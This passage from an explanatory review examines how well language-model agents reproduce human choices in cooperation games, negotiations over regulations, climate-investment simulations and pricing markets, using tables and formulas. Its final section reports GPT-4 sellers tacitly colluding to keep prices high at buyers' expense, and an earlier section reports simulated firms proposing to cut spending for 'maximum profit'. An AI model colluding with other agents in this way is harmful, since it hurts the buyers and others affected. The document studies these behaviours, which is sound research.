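With fixed neighbours, Llama 4's cooperation fell early and then levelled off, much as the students' did, and was similar on the two networks. But on the grid the model cooperated 8 points less than the students, even though the researchers had picked it for its closeness to them there. The other three conditions are a fairer test because they didn't affect the choice of model. In those, Llama 4's cooperation differed from the students' by −9, −5 and +4 points.

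These errors are small compared with those of most models in Bin Tareaf's study, and mostly in the opposite direction. They are small partly because Llama 4 was the best of nine candidates. The nine models behaved very differently, so an analyst who picked one without human data would probably have done worse.

### The same average from different players

On the grid, the standard deviation was 17 points among the students and only 7 among the agents. Some of any such spread is due to chance. If every player cooperated with the same probability p in each of n rounds, the standard deviation of their individual rates would be

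√(p(1 − p)/n)

For Llama 4's average of 0.291 over 51 rounds, this gives 0.064, almost as much as the 0.069 observed. The 625 agents therefore differed from each other little more than they would have if each had cooperated with the same probability in every round. For the students, chance alone would give 0.068, well below the 0.170 observed. Some students rarely cooperated and a few nearly always did.

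Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a similar comparison. They ranked the players in each population from least to most cooperative and averaged the gaps between players of the same rank. On the grid, the average gap between students and agents was 10.1 points. It fell to 8.5 points when they replaced the agents with simulated players who each cooperated at random, at the students' average rate. These random players came closer to the students than Llama 4 did in three of the four conditions, though they had the advantage of starting with the correct average.

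The agents varied nearly as much as the students only on the irregular network with fixed neighbours. This may be because they had different numbers of neighbours and so faced different situations, although the number of neighbours had no clear effect on cooperation among the students. The coin-flippers were closer to the students than the agents were in this condition too, so the agents' individual behaviour was probably distributed differently from the students' despite the similar standard deviation.

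The agents also followed a different rule from the students when responding to others. The students were moody conditional cooperators, a term used in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) for players whose response to their neighbours depends on their own last move. On the grid, students who had just cooperated did so again about 46% of the time if none of their neighbours had cooperated and about 58% if all of them had. Students who had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more neighbours cooperated, from 35% to 20%, perhaps because they were exploiting generous neighbours.

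Llama 4 often responded more strongly to its neighbours than the students did. On the grid, after a defection, neighbours' cooperation had the opposite effect on Llama 4 from its effect on the students. The typical error in the probability of cooperating was 24 percentage points after a defection and 40 after cooperation.

The difference is easier to see in the study's figures for how often players repeated their last move. Students on the grid repeated it 64.0% of the time and switched 36.0% of the time. A player has to switch back before making the same switch again, so about half of all switches, or 18% of all moves, were from cooperation to defection. Students cooperated in 36.8% of rounds, so a student who had just cooperated defected next about 49% of the time (18/36.8). The same calculation gives the other figures.

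| Chance of cooperating | Students | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| After cooperating | about 51% | about 28% |
| After defecting | about 28% | about 30% |

A student who had cooperated was much more likely to cooperate in the next round than one who had defected. For Llama 4 agents, the last move made practically no difference. The agents therefore had shorter runs of cooperation, and a forecast based on them would underestimate how long a truce lasts even if the overall rate of cooperation were right.

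An earlier simulation, without language models, showed the same mismatch between averages and individuals. Grujić and colleagues had 169 volunteers play a similar game on a smaller grid, then simulated it with a simple program that gave every player the volunteers' average response rule. The program reproduced the level at which cooperation settled, but not the players who always or mostly made the same choice. In the first part of the experiment, 15 volunteers always defected, 26 mostly defected and 3 always or mostly cooperated. The simulation also reproduced the spread among players only when Grujić and colleagues included these types separately.

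### Adding players who choose at random

Some of the students may have played without a stable strategy. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore replaced 20% of the agents with players who chose green or brown at random in every round. The table shows the effect on the grid with fixed neighbours.

| Comparison with the students | Llama 4 only | With 20% random players |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between individuals of the same rank | 10.1 points | 8.1 points |
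| Error in response after cooperating | 40 points | 26 points |
| Error in response after defecting | 24 points | 18 points |
| Correlation of round-to-round changes | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Error in overall cooperation per round | 9.8 points | 10.9 points |

The random players improved the match between individuals and made the rises and falls in cooperation more realistic, but they moved the overall level of cooperation slightly further from the human data. After a defection, the agents' behaviour still changed in the wrong direction. On the irregular network with fixed neighbours, the gap between individuals grew slightly, from 9.1 to 9.5 points.

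The researchers also tried other proportions of random players. The gap between individuals was smallest with 50% random players, at 3.7 points. The error in the response after cooperating kept shrinking up to 90% random players, where it was 3.5 points. This is probably because a random player cooperates half the time whatever happened before, and students who had just cooperated did so again about half the time. A population made up almost entirely of random players can therefore pass this check, although at 90% it did worse than Llama 4 alone on the gap between individuals and the overall level.

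Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues take the improvement from adding random players as a sign that realistic simulations need some inconsistent behaviour, not as a correction that makes the model human-like. Their evidence comes mainly from one selected model and one experiment with teenagers, although Qwen3 32B also varied less than the students, and 20 repeated runs of Llama 4 gave similar response patterns. They think matching the average may be enough to forecast the overall level of cooperation in conditions close to the original experiment's. It isn't enough to predict the effect of a new sanction or a broken promise, and adding random players doesn't help, because they don't respond to either.

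## Aligned and base models as predictors of human choices

Park and colleagues blamed instruction tuning for the overly agreeable residents of Smallville. Chatbot developers first train a model to predict the next word in text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of, which produces an aligned model. Some developers publish both versions, so researchers can test what the second stage of training changes. Aligned versions are worse at predicting how people behave in long interactions. But the second stage doesn't reliably make models more cooperative, and in one large comparison it made them much less so.

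### How approval could turn into cooperation

The second stage often begins with demonstrations, example answers that the model learns to imitate. Raters then compare answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, argue that raters prefer cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, while people in real games also bluff and retaliate. If so, a model trained on raters' approval would describe behaviour that people endorse instead of how they act.

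In theory, the best a model can do under the standard form of this training is

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

where the reward reflects how much raters like an answer, and β sets how strongly the training penalises departures from the base model. Suppose the base model cooperates 60% of the time, and raters like cooperation enough to multiply its odds by 12.7. The odds go from 1.5 to 19, so the aligned model cooperates 95% of the time. Defections fall from 40 in every 100 choices to 5, and so the training also narrows the range of behaviour.

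Suppose the base model cooperates only 20% of the time after a betrayal. The same multiplier raises that to 76%. A betrayal then lowers cooperation by 40 points in the base model but only 19 in the aligned model, so a simulation using the aligned model would show too much cooperation and too little response to betrayal. Raters may approve of standing up to a cheat, in which case the multiplier would be smaller after a betrayal.

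### Predicting 10,050 decisions

To test their account, Shapira and colleagues had 120 pairs of base and aligned models predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. Each model read the record of a game up to the point where a person had to choose, and the researchers looked up the probability it gave to each permitted answer as the next word. If a model gave "accept" 54% and "reject" 36%, its prediction was 54/90, or a 60% chance of acceptance.

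The researchers then calculated how closely each version's predictions correlated with people's actual decisions, and counted the version with the higher correlation as the better predictor. They left out pairs in which either version put too little probability on the permitted answers, or in which neither predicted the decisions even moderately well.

| Decisions | Base version won | Aligned version won |
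|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Whether to buy from a seller who may be lying | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game | 81 | 13 |
| Two-player games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted human choices better than their aligned versions in 213 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games. The comparisons aren't independent, since 97 of them involve Qwen models, but the advantage appeared across model families and held when both versions received identical plain text. Aligned versions did better in lotteries and in games played once. They also won the first round of bargaining, 61 comparisons to 32, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. Aligned models therefore seem to have trouble predicting how people react to what has already happened. By year five of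 the simulated pact, the prompt contains four years of history, which makes it more like the games in which the aligned versions lost.

The study is less direct evidence of prosocial bias than it may seem, because correlation ignores the overall level of cooperation. A model that predicts cooperation rates of 70, 80 and 90% where people cooperate 30, 40 and 50% of the time has a perfect correlation but overestimates cooperation by 40 percentage points.

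The word "normative" in the title also covers two different things. In games played once, the aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect. Raters supposedly prefer kindness, so their preference can't explain why a model would move towards this equilibrium.

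### The cost of being too sure

Two other studies use scores that do penalise a wrong level. A common one, the log score, charges a model −ln(p) for each decision, where p is the probability it gave to what the person actually did. Suppose 60% of people cooperate and the model gives cooperation 95%. The charge is 0.05 for each cooperator and 3.00 for each defector, so on average the model pays

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 3.00 = 1.23

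A model that predicted 60% would have a log loss of 0.67, and one that predicted 50% would have a log loss of 0.69. The confident model does worse than the 50% prediction, even though it correctly predicts the more common choice.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) applied this score to transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Base models scored better than their post-trained counterparts in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people.

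Overconfidence is only part of the reason. After the extra training, the models' top choice was right less often, which wouldn't have happened if the training had only made them surer of the same answers. The gap was largest in reasoning and language tasks, which include deciding whether a string of letters such as "bunkpunk" is a word. A preference for kindness can't explain errors there, so any prosocial bias from this training is probably one part of a broader shift away from human behaviour.

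Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, reached a more favourable result for alignment. They asked 45 models to predict how groups of people split over the answers to a question, using 20 datasets. The basic score is

100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even split's distance from people)

If 60% of people choose an action and the model predicts 95%, the model is 35 points off. Predicting an even split would be only 10 points off, so the model's score is −250. If 90% of people had chosen the action, the same prediction would score +87.5. Hu and colleagues actually divide by an average over the whole dataset, which makes such scores less extreme. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

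Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed and lowered them where people were most divided. For a question with two answers, the break-even point corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. People cooperate 37% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which is well within the range where tuning lowered scores. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning raised scores by 6.5 points directly, probably because models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.7 points by narrowing the models' answers.

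The direct gain may be partly an artefact, because the aligned models stated their predictions as percentages, while the researchers read the base models' predictions from word probabilities. Even the best models did very badly, often worse than an even split, at predicting answers to questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs. That result still fits the approval account well, because developers train models not to show these traits.

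The three studies disagree less than they seem to. Hu and colleagues used single questions, and Shapira and colleagues also found that alignment can help with those. Binz and colleagues used transcripts that each contain a participant's whole session. A base model is trained only to continue text, and the participant's earlier choices give it a pattern to continue.

### A task with a right answer

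Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found that reasoning mode, which is also a product of the second stage, moved models closer to people. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, cites this as the opposite of what Binz and colleagues found. In Guiomar and Torre's task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then guesses which one is different. The 46 people who finished the experiment were right in about 61% of games, and the best possible strategy is right in 68%.

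Across eight models, reasoning cut the losses from drawing the wrong conclusion by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from trying uninformative buttons by only 3.0. The task has a right answer and people are good at it, so a model that improves will usually become more human-like too. That doesn't hold in a social dilemma, where people are divided and no choice is correct. The study's "Base" category means models limited to a one-word answer, including aligned ones. The study therefore doesn't compare training stages, and the two findings can both be true.

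### Less cooperation after training

None of these studies shows whether the second stage raises or lowers cooperation. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this in seven families of small open-weight models. They tested each family as a base model, after training on demonstrations, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of a model played each other for 200 rounds, with up to 40 earlier rounds in the prompt. In the table, the first figure is for the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and the second for the least favourable.

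| Game | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60%, 57% | 43%, 34% | 42%, 31% |
| Shared resource | 68%, 66% | 31%, 27% | 24%, 20% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (three players) | 54%, 54% | 16%, 13% | 12%, 9% |
| Volunteering for a shared benefit | 81%, 70% | 52%, 42% | 46%, 34% |

Cooperation fell sharply, mostly during training on demonstrations, before any training on preferences. The preference stage had the expected effect in one setting, public goods games played once, where it raised contributions by an average of 9 points over the demonstration stage. That advantage disappeared in repeated play.

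Memory explains some of the difference. Showing a model 40 earlier rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 point in base models, 8 points in models trained on demonstrations, and 11 points in models that had completed the final training stage. Liu and colleagues suggest that partners who answer each other's defections can get stuck defecting, because each new defection enters the record that both of them see. The study has no human baseline. Its models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

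They do fit the wide range that Affonso found among commercial models, some of which almost never cooperated. All of those models were aligned, so alignment alone can't explain why they differ. The explanation must lie in what each developer's training rewards. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems, where they reward correct answers. A model that handles a social dilemma as another such problem may give defection as the correct answer, though this is only a guess. But in one family that Liu and colleagues followed through seven training stages, a late round of instruction-following training raised cooperation again. "Alignment" covers many kinds of training, which can either raise or lower cooperation.

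### Other reasons a model might cooperate

Some cooperation may come from the text used in the first stage, if people write more approvingly about cooperation than about cheating. The base models' higher rates seem to support this, but their 54% in the prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence because it could come from guessing. A model that ignored the payoffs and guessed would cooperate 50% of the time, 13 percentage points above the human rate of 37%, and the base models' rate hardly changed when the benefit to others of each point given away fell from 2.4 points to 1.1. The shared-resource and volunteering games are stronger evidence for the text explanation, since base models cooperated well above half the time in them.

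Aligned models can also be insensitive to payoffs. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that GPT-4o cooperated more than people in three kinds of game, and that changing the payoffs made little difference. GPT-4o's cooperation rates were too high to be explained by guessing, but a failure to weigh the incentives might explain them.

Recognising a textbook game is a less convincing explanation for the models' cooperation, because the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma is to defect. The words in the prompt matter more. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), three large instruction-tuned models played 50 rounds without reasoning and cooperated every time, although the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. They still did so when the game's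 name was removed or the payoffs were rescaled, but they no longer cooperated every time when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

They also read off the provisional answer of a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, after each of its 32 layers. The model leaned towards defection for the first three quarters of the layers, rose to a 95% probability of cooperating just before the end, and finished at 39%. By adjusting a single direction in the model's internal activity, they could move its choice from certain defection to near-certain cooperation. Because all four models were instruction-tuned, these experiments can't show which training stage created the response to those words.

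Wording doesn't explain every case of cooperation. The Qwen model that Gao and Raffo tested cooperated in every round when the options were called blue and yellow, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 70% of the time when the options were labeled with random letters. Raters' approval remains a plausible cause of cooperation in models like these, but nobody outside Anthropic can compare Claude with its base version.

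Base models avoid the effects of alignment but are hard to run as agents in a simulation. Andric notes that they rarely keep to the output format an agent needs, and when Shapira and colleagues made the end of the prompt less structured, the probability of a permitted answer fell from about 90% to below 10%. An analyst can more easily use a base model as a predictor, by giving it the record of a real negotiation and reading off the probability of each possible next move. Another option is to train an aligned model on human choices, which a later section covers.

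## Simulated negotiations over a regulation

Governments have to agree on a pact before they can keep or break it. Most of the games so far leave out this negotiation, because players choose between fixed options. Andric studied it by having language-model agents negotiate over regulations. The agents almost never reached a deal unless they kept a particular kind of notes.

The set-up resembles negotiated rulemaking, a US practice in which an agency invites the affected parties to agree on a rule before it formally proposes one. If they can't agree, the agency decides for itself.

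### Five parties and fifteen turns

In the first scenario, a Capital Markets Authority wants to restrict banks' trading on their own account. It negotiates over five issues with an investment bank, a trade association, a Public Interest Alliance that wants tighter rules, and Continental Bank, which has about $5 billion of revenue to protect. The second scenario is the same, except that the industry is united. In the third, the parties negotiate over who loses electricity first in an emergency.

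One agent plays each party, including the authority. On each turn, an agent receives a private brief with its goals and red lines, some background, and a record of the last five turns. It must support, oppose, concede, counter or exit, and add a short public explanation. The five agents speak in rounds, and each gets three turns, for a total of 15. (Real negotiated rulemakings completed by 1996 took an average of 835 days.) Every prompt includes the rule that the authority will decide unresolved issues after turn 15, "based on positions taken".

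A fixed rule then classifies the ending from the last ten turns. A run counts as a compromise if at least 30% of those turns are concessions, made by at least two agents. It counts as a consensus if at least 80% are concessions or support, including every turn in the latest full round. If neither applies and nobody has walked out, the authority decides and the run counts as ending without agreement. The rule does not require the parties to accept the same text, so a run can count as a compromise even if they never do.

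The runs with GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode are the easiest to follow, because in all 45 the parties counter on every one of the 15 turns. In the trading scenario, the authority speaks first and counters before anyone has made a proposal, explaining that it can't endorse a "direction" without a concrete draft. The other four parties counter on turns two to five. On turn six the authority sees five counters in the record and adds another, and the parties keep countering through turn 14. On turn 15, the last turn, the Public Interest Alliance refuses to support a rule with open-ended exemptions and counters again. The last ten turns contain no concession, so the authority decides.

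### What the notebook changed

Andric ran each model 15 times in each scenario, with and without a private notebook. Before every move, the agent rewrote all five fields of the notebook: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, an assessment of the opponents, and the open issues. The table shows how many of 45 runs ended in agreement.

| Model | No notebook | Reasoning mode, no notebook | Notebook |
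|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | – | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The agents reached agreement in 141 of 180 runs with the notebook and in 1 of 315 without it. In one of Gemini's notebook runs, Continental Bank gives way on turn seven, accepting a proposed "safe harbor" because it offers legal certainty for the bank's business. The authority concedes on turn 11, and the run ends there in a compromise.

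To find out which feature of the notebook mattered, Andric tried several alternatives, mostly with Gemini:

- More room to write, but no notebook: no agreements in 90 runs.
- Three other five-field notebooks, for general notes rather than notes on the bargaining: none in 60.
- Private thinking in any form the agent liked: none in 15.
- A summary of each party's concessions and the time left, written by the program: none in 15, and every move was a counter.
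- The original notebook without the vocabulary of concessions: agreement in all 10 runs.

The agents therefore had to write the notes on the bargaining themselves. Andric suggests that writing them helps the agents recognise when a deal is close, but the experiments can't confirm this. Alternatively, a form that requires them to record at every turn what each side has given up may imply that they are expected to give something up. Removing the word "concessions" wouldn't change that. If this is the reason, the notebook has the flaw that Zhou and colleagues look for under minimal control, since the prompt encourages the behaviour under study.

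Whatever the mechanism, adding five fields to the prompt moved Gemini from no deals to deals in 96% of runs, although the parties, their goals and the deadline stayed the same. If the five governments had to negotiate their pact before signing it, an analyst could forecast failure or success depending on whether the program included such fields, which a programmer might regard as a technical detail.

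### Solvers and samplers

Reasoning mode made the bargaining look very different in one model. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek's agents softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves. Andric measured the variety of moves within a run by normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 5

where p is the share of turns that used each of the five actions. H is 0 if a run repeats one action and 1 if it uses all five equally often. DeepSeek averaged 0.54, roughly the score of a run with ten counters, three supports and two oppositions. That is within the range of the notebook runs, yet all 15 ended without agreement.

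The classification rule might have missed some deals, because these runs contained 41 expressions of support but only eight concessions, and support alone can't produce a compromise. Andric therefore read the closing turns and found that in every run, at least one party was still rejecting another's central demand, most often the utilities' demand to recover their costs.

Andric explains the problem by distinguishing solvers from samplers. A solver looks for the best move, while a sampler should reproduce the spread of human behaviour, including late concessions, misjudgements and failed talks. If 30 of 100 real negotiators would concede at a given point, a good sampler asked 100 times concedes about 30 times, while a perfect solver gives the same answer every time. A forecast needs a sampler, but developers mostly advertise their models' strength as solvers, and a good solver isn't necessarily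 a good sampler. *PieArena* (2026) reports that leading models negotiate business-school cases at the level of MBA students, but a model could match the students' results without negotiating as they do.

DeepSeek's moves varied even though its negotiations ended the same way, so someone who checked only for variety would have approved it. Reasoning made contributions rarer in several public goods experiments, but it didn't make agreement rarer here because almost no runs reached agreement without it. When Andric gave DeepSeek more room to reason, agreement rose slightly, to two of 45 runs, still far below the 41 with the notebook.

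### How much disagreement is plausible?

No people have played Andric's scenarios, so there is no human baseline. Andric instead checks whether the endings are too lopsided to be plausible. A model fails if nearly all its runs end without agreement or if nearly all end in compromise.

The test allows for the small number of runs. If all n runs end the same way, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate (by a method called the Wilson interval) is

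n / (n + 3.84)

The limit is 80% for 15 runs and 97% for the 135 reasoning runs together. Andric compares these limits with human data. People reject about 16% of ultimatum offers, and only a minority of experimental negotiations end in impasse. Negotiated rulemaking, the closest parallel, reaches full consensus in roughly a third of proceedings.

If two thirds of real proceedings fall short of full consensus, a simulated failure rate that could be as low as 80% is not very far off, so a single set of 15 runs is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. Most of the evidence against them comes from the same result recurring across four models and three scenarios.

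The real rate also depends on what counts as success. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, counted 67 negotiated rulemakings that US agencies had announced by the end of 1996. The agencies had abandoned 13, issued final rules in 35 and not yet finished 19. But a final rule doesn't require full consensus. The Environmental Protection Agency completed one on farmworkers and pesticides even though a party had left the talks. More recently, the US Department of Education announced consensus on three packages of higher-education rules in a row.

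If the one-third figure is accurate, Gemini's bias was about −33 percentage points without the notebook and +62 with it. The notebook runs also fail the test, since even the lower limit for Gemini's compromise rate is 82%. Andric accepts this and presents the notebook only as proof that agreement was possible, not as a way to make the agents realistic.

GPT-5.2's results show how easily a simulation could pass by luck. With the notebook, the model reached agreement in five of 15 runs of the first trading scenario, exactly a third. Someone who ran only that version could present the match as validation, but the same model with the same notebook reached agreement in 13 of 15 runs of the electricity scenario.

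### Was holding out the right move?

The agents may have had good reason not to settle. The simulation does not penalize them for failing to agree, and a prompt stating that the authority will decide "based on positions taken" could even encourage them to hold a firm position to the end. If so, the universal deadlock would reflect the rules of the simulation rather than a defect in the models.

Andric's main reply comes from negotiators written in ordinary code, which played the first trading scenario under the same rules.

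| Strategy | Agreements in 15 runs |
|---|---|
| Always counter | 0 |
| Concede mainly after somebody else has softened | 0 |
| Support once others have softened enough | 7 |
| Concede more readily as the deadline approaches | 14 |
| The same, with 10% random moves | 13 |
| A mixture of the four strategies that can soften | 13 |

Under the deadline strategy, an agent concedes on turn t with probability (t/15)^β, where β varies between agents from 0.5 to 3. An agent with β = 1 has a 33% chance of conceding on turn five and an 80% chance on turn 12. With β = 3, the chances are 4% and 51%. These agents don't wait for others to concede, so one of them soon does. Agents that concede mainly when others soften produced results like DeepSeek's, with some softening but no deals. GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode behaves like the strategy that always counters.

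These results show that the parties could reach agreement by simple means, but not that agreement was in their interest, since the scenarios assign no payoffs and the scripted agents concede only because their code requires it. Andric also points out that the notebook produced agreement under the same deadline. But if holding out was the best move, the agents with notebooks conceded too much.

A better reply is that a sampler should do what people do, whether or not it is the best move. Real negotiators also know that the agency will decide if they fail to agree, and some of them still settle. But their incentives differ somewhat from those of the simulated negotiators. In the education talks, NAICU, an association of private US colleges, wrote in its *Washington Update* that it expected the department's proposed rule to follow the negotiated text closely because the committee had reached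 consensus. Real parties can thus gain influence over the rule by agreeing. Andric's prompts specify what happens to unresolved issues, but the standard text on the deadline offers no such reward for a deal. That omission could explain part of the deadlock, and a version with payoffs for each outcome would help show whether it does.

### Outside options and undelivered deals

*Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Jiang and Akçakır, 2025) used role-plays in which the parties have a BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) to fall back on if the talks fail. A seller with another offer of $900, for example, has no reason to accept $800. Models not told to cooperate succeeded 50 to 80% less often than models that were, and 50 to 60% less often than people in earlier studies. Giving the agents agreeable personalities made little difference.

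This points to a negative bias, as Andric's runs without the notebook do, and it comes with a human comparison, though a loose one because the people took part in other studies. The published abstract also doesn't name the models or report the number of runs. Jiang and Akçakır conclude that models need explicit instructions to approximate human negotiation, but in a forecast such instructions would partly determine the result.

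A simulated deal can also turn out to be worth little. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's trade over five years. A program checks each signed deal and calculates how much the exporters can deliver. Suppose an exporter can supply 100 units but has promised 80 to one country and 60 to another. If both have equal priority, they receive 57 and 43. The program then updates each country's economy and scores it on an index of growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and supply targets.

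| Type of agent | Proposals agreed | Final economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model | 75% | 57.1 |
| Language model with memory of the talks | 80% | 60.2 |
| Language model that also learns from past deliveries | 85% | 68.8 |

All three language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and their agreement rates were only ten points apart, so not every design change matters as much as Andric's notebook. Kong and colleagues argue that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of deals. In this table, the agreement rate ranks the five types correctly but understates some differences. For example, the last two types are five points apart in agreement and almost nine in economic score.

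TradeWar includes no comparison with humans, and Kong and colleagues say they designed it to compare agents, not to predict trade policy or model real diplomacy. Its distinction between reaching an agreement and carrying it out still applies to real negotiations. For example, Coglianese describes a negotiated US rule on cleaner gasoline that one report called nearly litigation-proof. The American Petroleum Institute, which had a seat on the negotiating committee, challenged the final rule in court within ten days of its publication.

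## Climate investment and market simulations

*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) uses language models to simulate the companies and investors that decide how much money goes into cutting emissions. The simulated companies spent more on the climate than would have been best even for all of them together. In ordinary markets, by contrast, sellers cooperate by keeping prices high at the buyers' expense.

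### Three companies and a warming climate

The study uses a game called InvestESG, where ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, three areas in which investors rate companies. Three companies and five investors play ten rounds, each representing a decade. The companies' capital grows by 260% a round, but climate disasters, which become more likely over time, can destroy part of it. A company can spend some of its capital on mitigation, which slows the rise in disaster risk for all three companies and raises its own ESG score. Investors see the scores and choose which companies to fund, weighing ESG against profit.

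A sample table from the study helps explain why mitigation is a dilemma. A company that spends 1% of its capital, or $0.17 trillion, on mitigation reduces its own expected losses by $0.010 trillion per decade, or 0.06% of its capital. If the protection lasts nine decades and the losses grow in line with capital, the company saves only about 0.54%, so a selfish company wouldn't pay. But if the other two companies are the same size, each of them also saves that much, and the total saving is 1.6%.

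The researchers compared GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini with three other kinds of player:

- learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to maximise their own reward
- a planner, a single program of this kind that controls all the companies' capital and maximises their total profit
- three people, who played the game once

Both models invested far more in mitigation than the learning agents, and also more than the planner. The researchers then tried several changes:

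- A table of costs and benefits in the prompt lowered the models' spending, but not to the planner's level.
- Neutral wording, with "Option 1" in place of mitigation, had a similar effect.
- Letting the companies talk to each other lowered spending substantially.
- Giving the investors motives taken from a survey, in which 48% saw no reason to invest in ESG, also lowered it. With GPT-4.1, the companies then spent less than the learning agents.

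The researchers attribute the overspending partly to weak numerical reasoning and partly to values the models picked up in training. The table is poor evidence of weak numerical reasoning. It counted only the losses prevented in the next decade, so every option showed a net loss, and the prompt told the models to pay attention to the column showing this. A model could respond by spending less without calculating any better. The neutral wording is better evidence that climate language affects spending, but it also removed the job title "Chief Sustainability Officer", which could encourage spending on sustainability.

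Competition for investors may explain some of the rest. The planner has no investors to attract, whereas a company can win funding from investors by scoring better than its rivals. Once the companies could talk to each other, one proposed that they all spend nothing, to restore "sector unity for maximum profit". This suggests that they had been outspending each other for profit rather than out of goodwill towards the climate. But the learning agents also had investors to attract and spent little, so the models may have overestimated what a good score was worth.

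Prosocial bias is measured against what people would do, so models that spend more than the planner aren't necessarily biased. The three human players also overspent, and were closer to the models than to the learning agents. The bias could therefore be close to zero, though one game with one group isn't enough to establish its size or even its direction. Adjusting the models to match the planner might make them less like people.

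### Role descriptions against payoffs

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested how much a role description can affect the result. Each of their four agents makes one choice. The industrialist decides whether to pollute, the government whether to regulate, the environmental activist whether to campaign, and the citizen whether to buy green products.

In 41 of the 53 scenarios, all four making the green choice is a Nash equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium is for all four to make the opposite choice, which the study calls the tragedy of the commons. In one of those 12, an embargo makes clean production impossible and polluting seven times as profitable as usual.

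The researchers varied whether the prompt described each role's motives and whether it included the payoffs. Every version kept the role names. With the motives described, the agents almost never reached the tragedy equilibrium, even when the prompt listed every payoff. The table shows how often they reached it without those descriptions.

| Model | Tragedy scenarios, payoffs shown | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown |
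|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90% | 96% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 96% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 98% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 98% | 93% |

Once Qwen2.5 32B could see the payoffs, it mostly missed the green equilibrium, so it had not simply started following the payoffs. The measure is strict, though, because one dissenting agent is enough to miss an equilibrium. If each of the four agents independently made the green choice 64% of the time, all four would do so in only 0.64⁴ ≈ 17% of runs. A single agent can also determine the tragedy rate, since an activist that always campaigns would keep it at zero whatever the industrialist did.

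These results show that the agents are sensitive to the prompt. Whether they also show excess goodwill depends on what the payoffs are supposed to include. Real activists often campaign even when it leaves them worse off, so an agent that does the same may be realistic, but an industrialist agent that gives up profits any real company would take is not. No people have played these scenarios, so there is no human baseline. Even so, an analyst who describes one of the five governments in the prompt as a responsible global leader may have decided whether it keeps the pact before the incentives have any effect.

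### When cooperation harms buyers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each unit costs 1 to make. A seller charging p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells this many units:

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

If each seller picks its best price given the other's, both charge 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both companies would charge 1.92. The formula gives these profits per round for a seller choosing between the two prices.

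| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.92 | 34 | 12 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 37 | 22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the sellers cooperate by charging 1.92. When both charge 1.92 instead of 1.47, buyers, who have no move in the game, pay 31% more per unit and buy 73 units instead of 94. Economists call this kind of cooperation collusion, or tacit collusion if the sellers never communicate. A simulation with a prosocial bias would predict prices that are too high, and a regulator relying on it might block a harmless merger.

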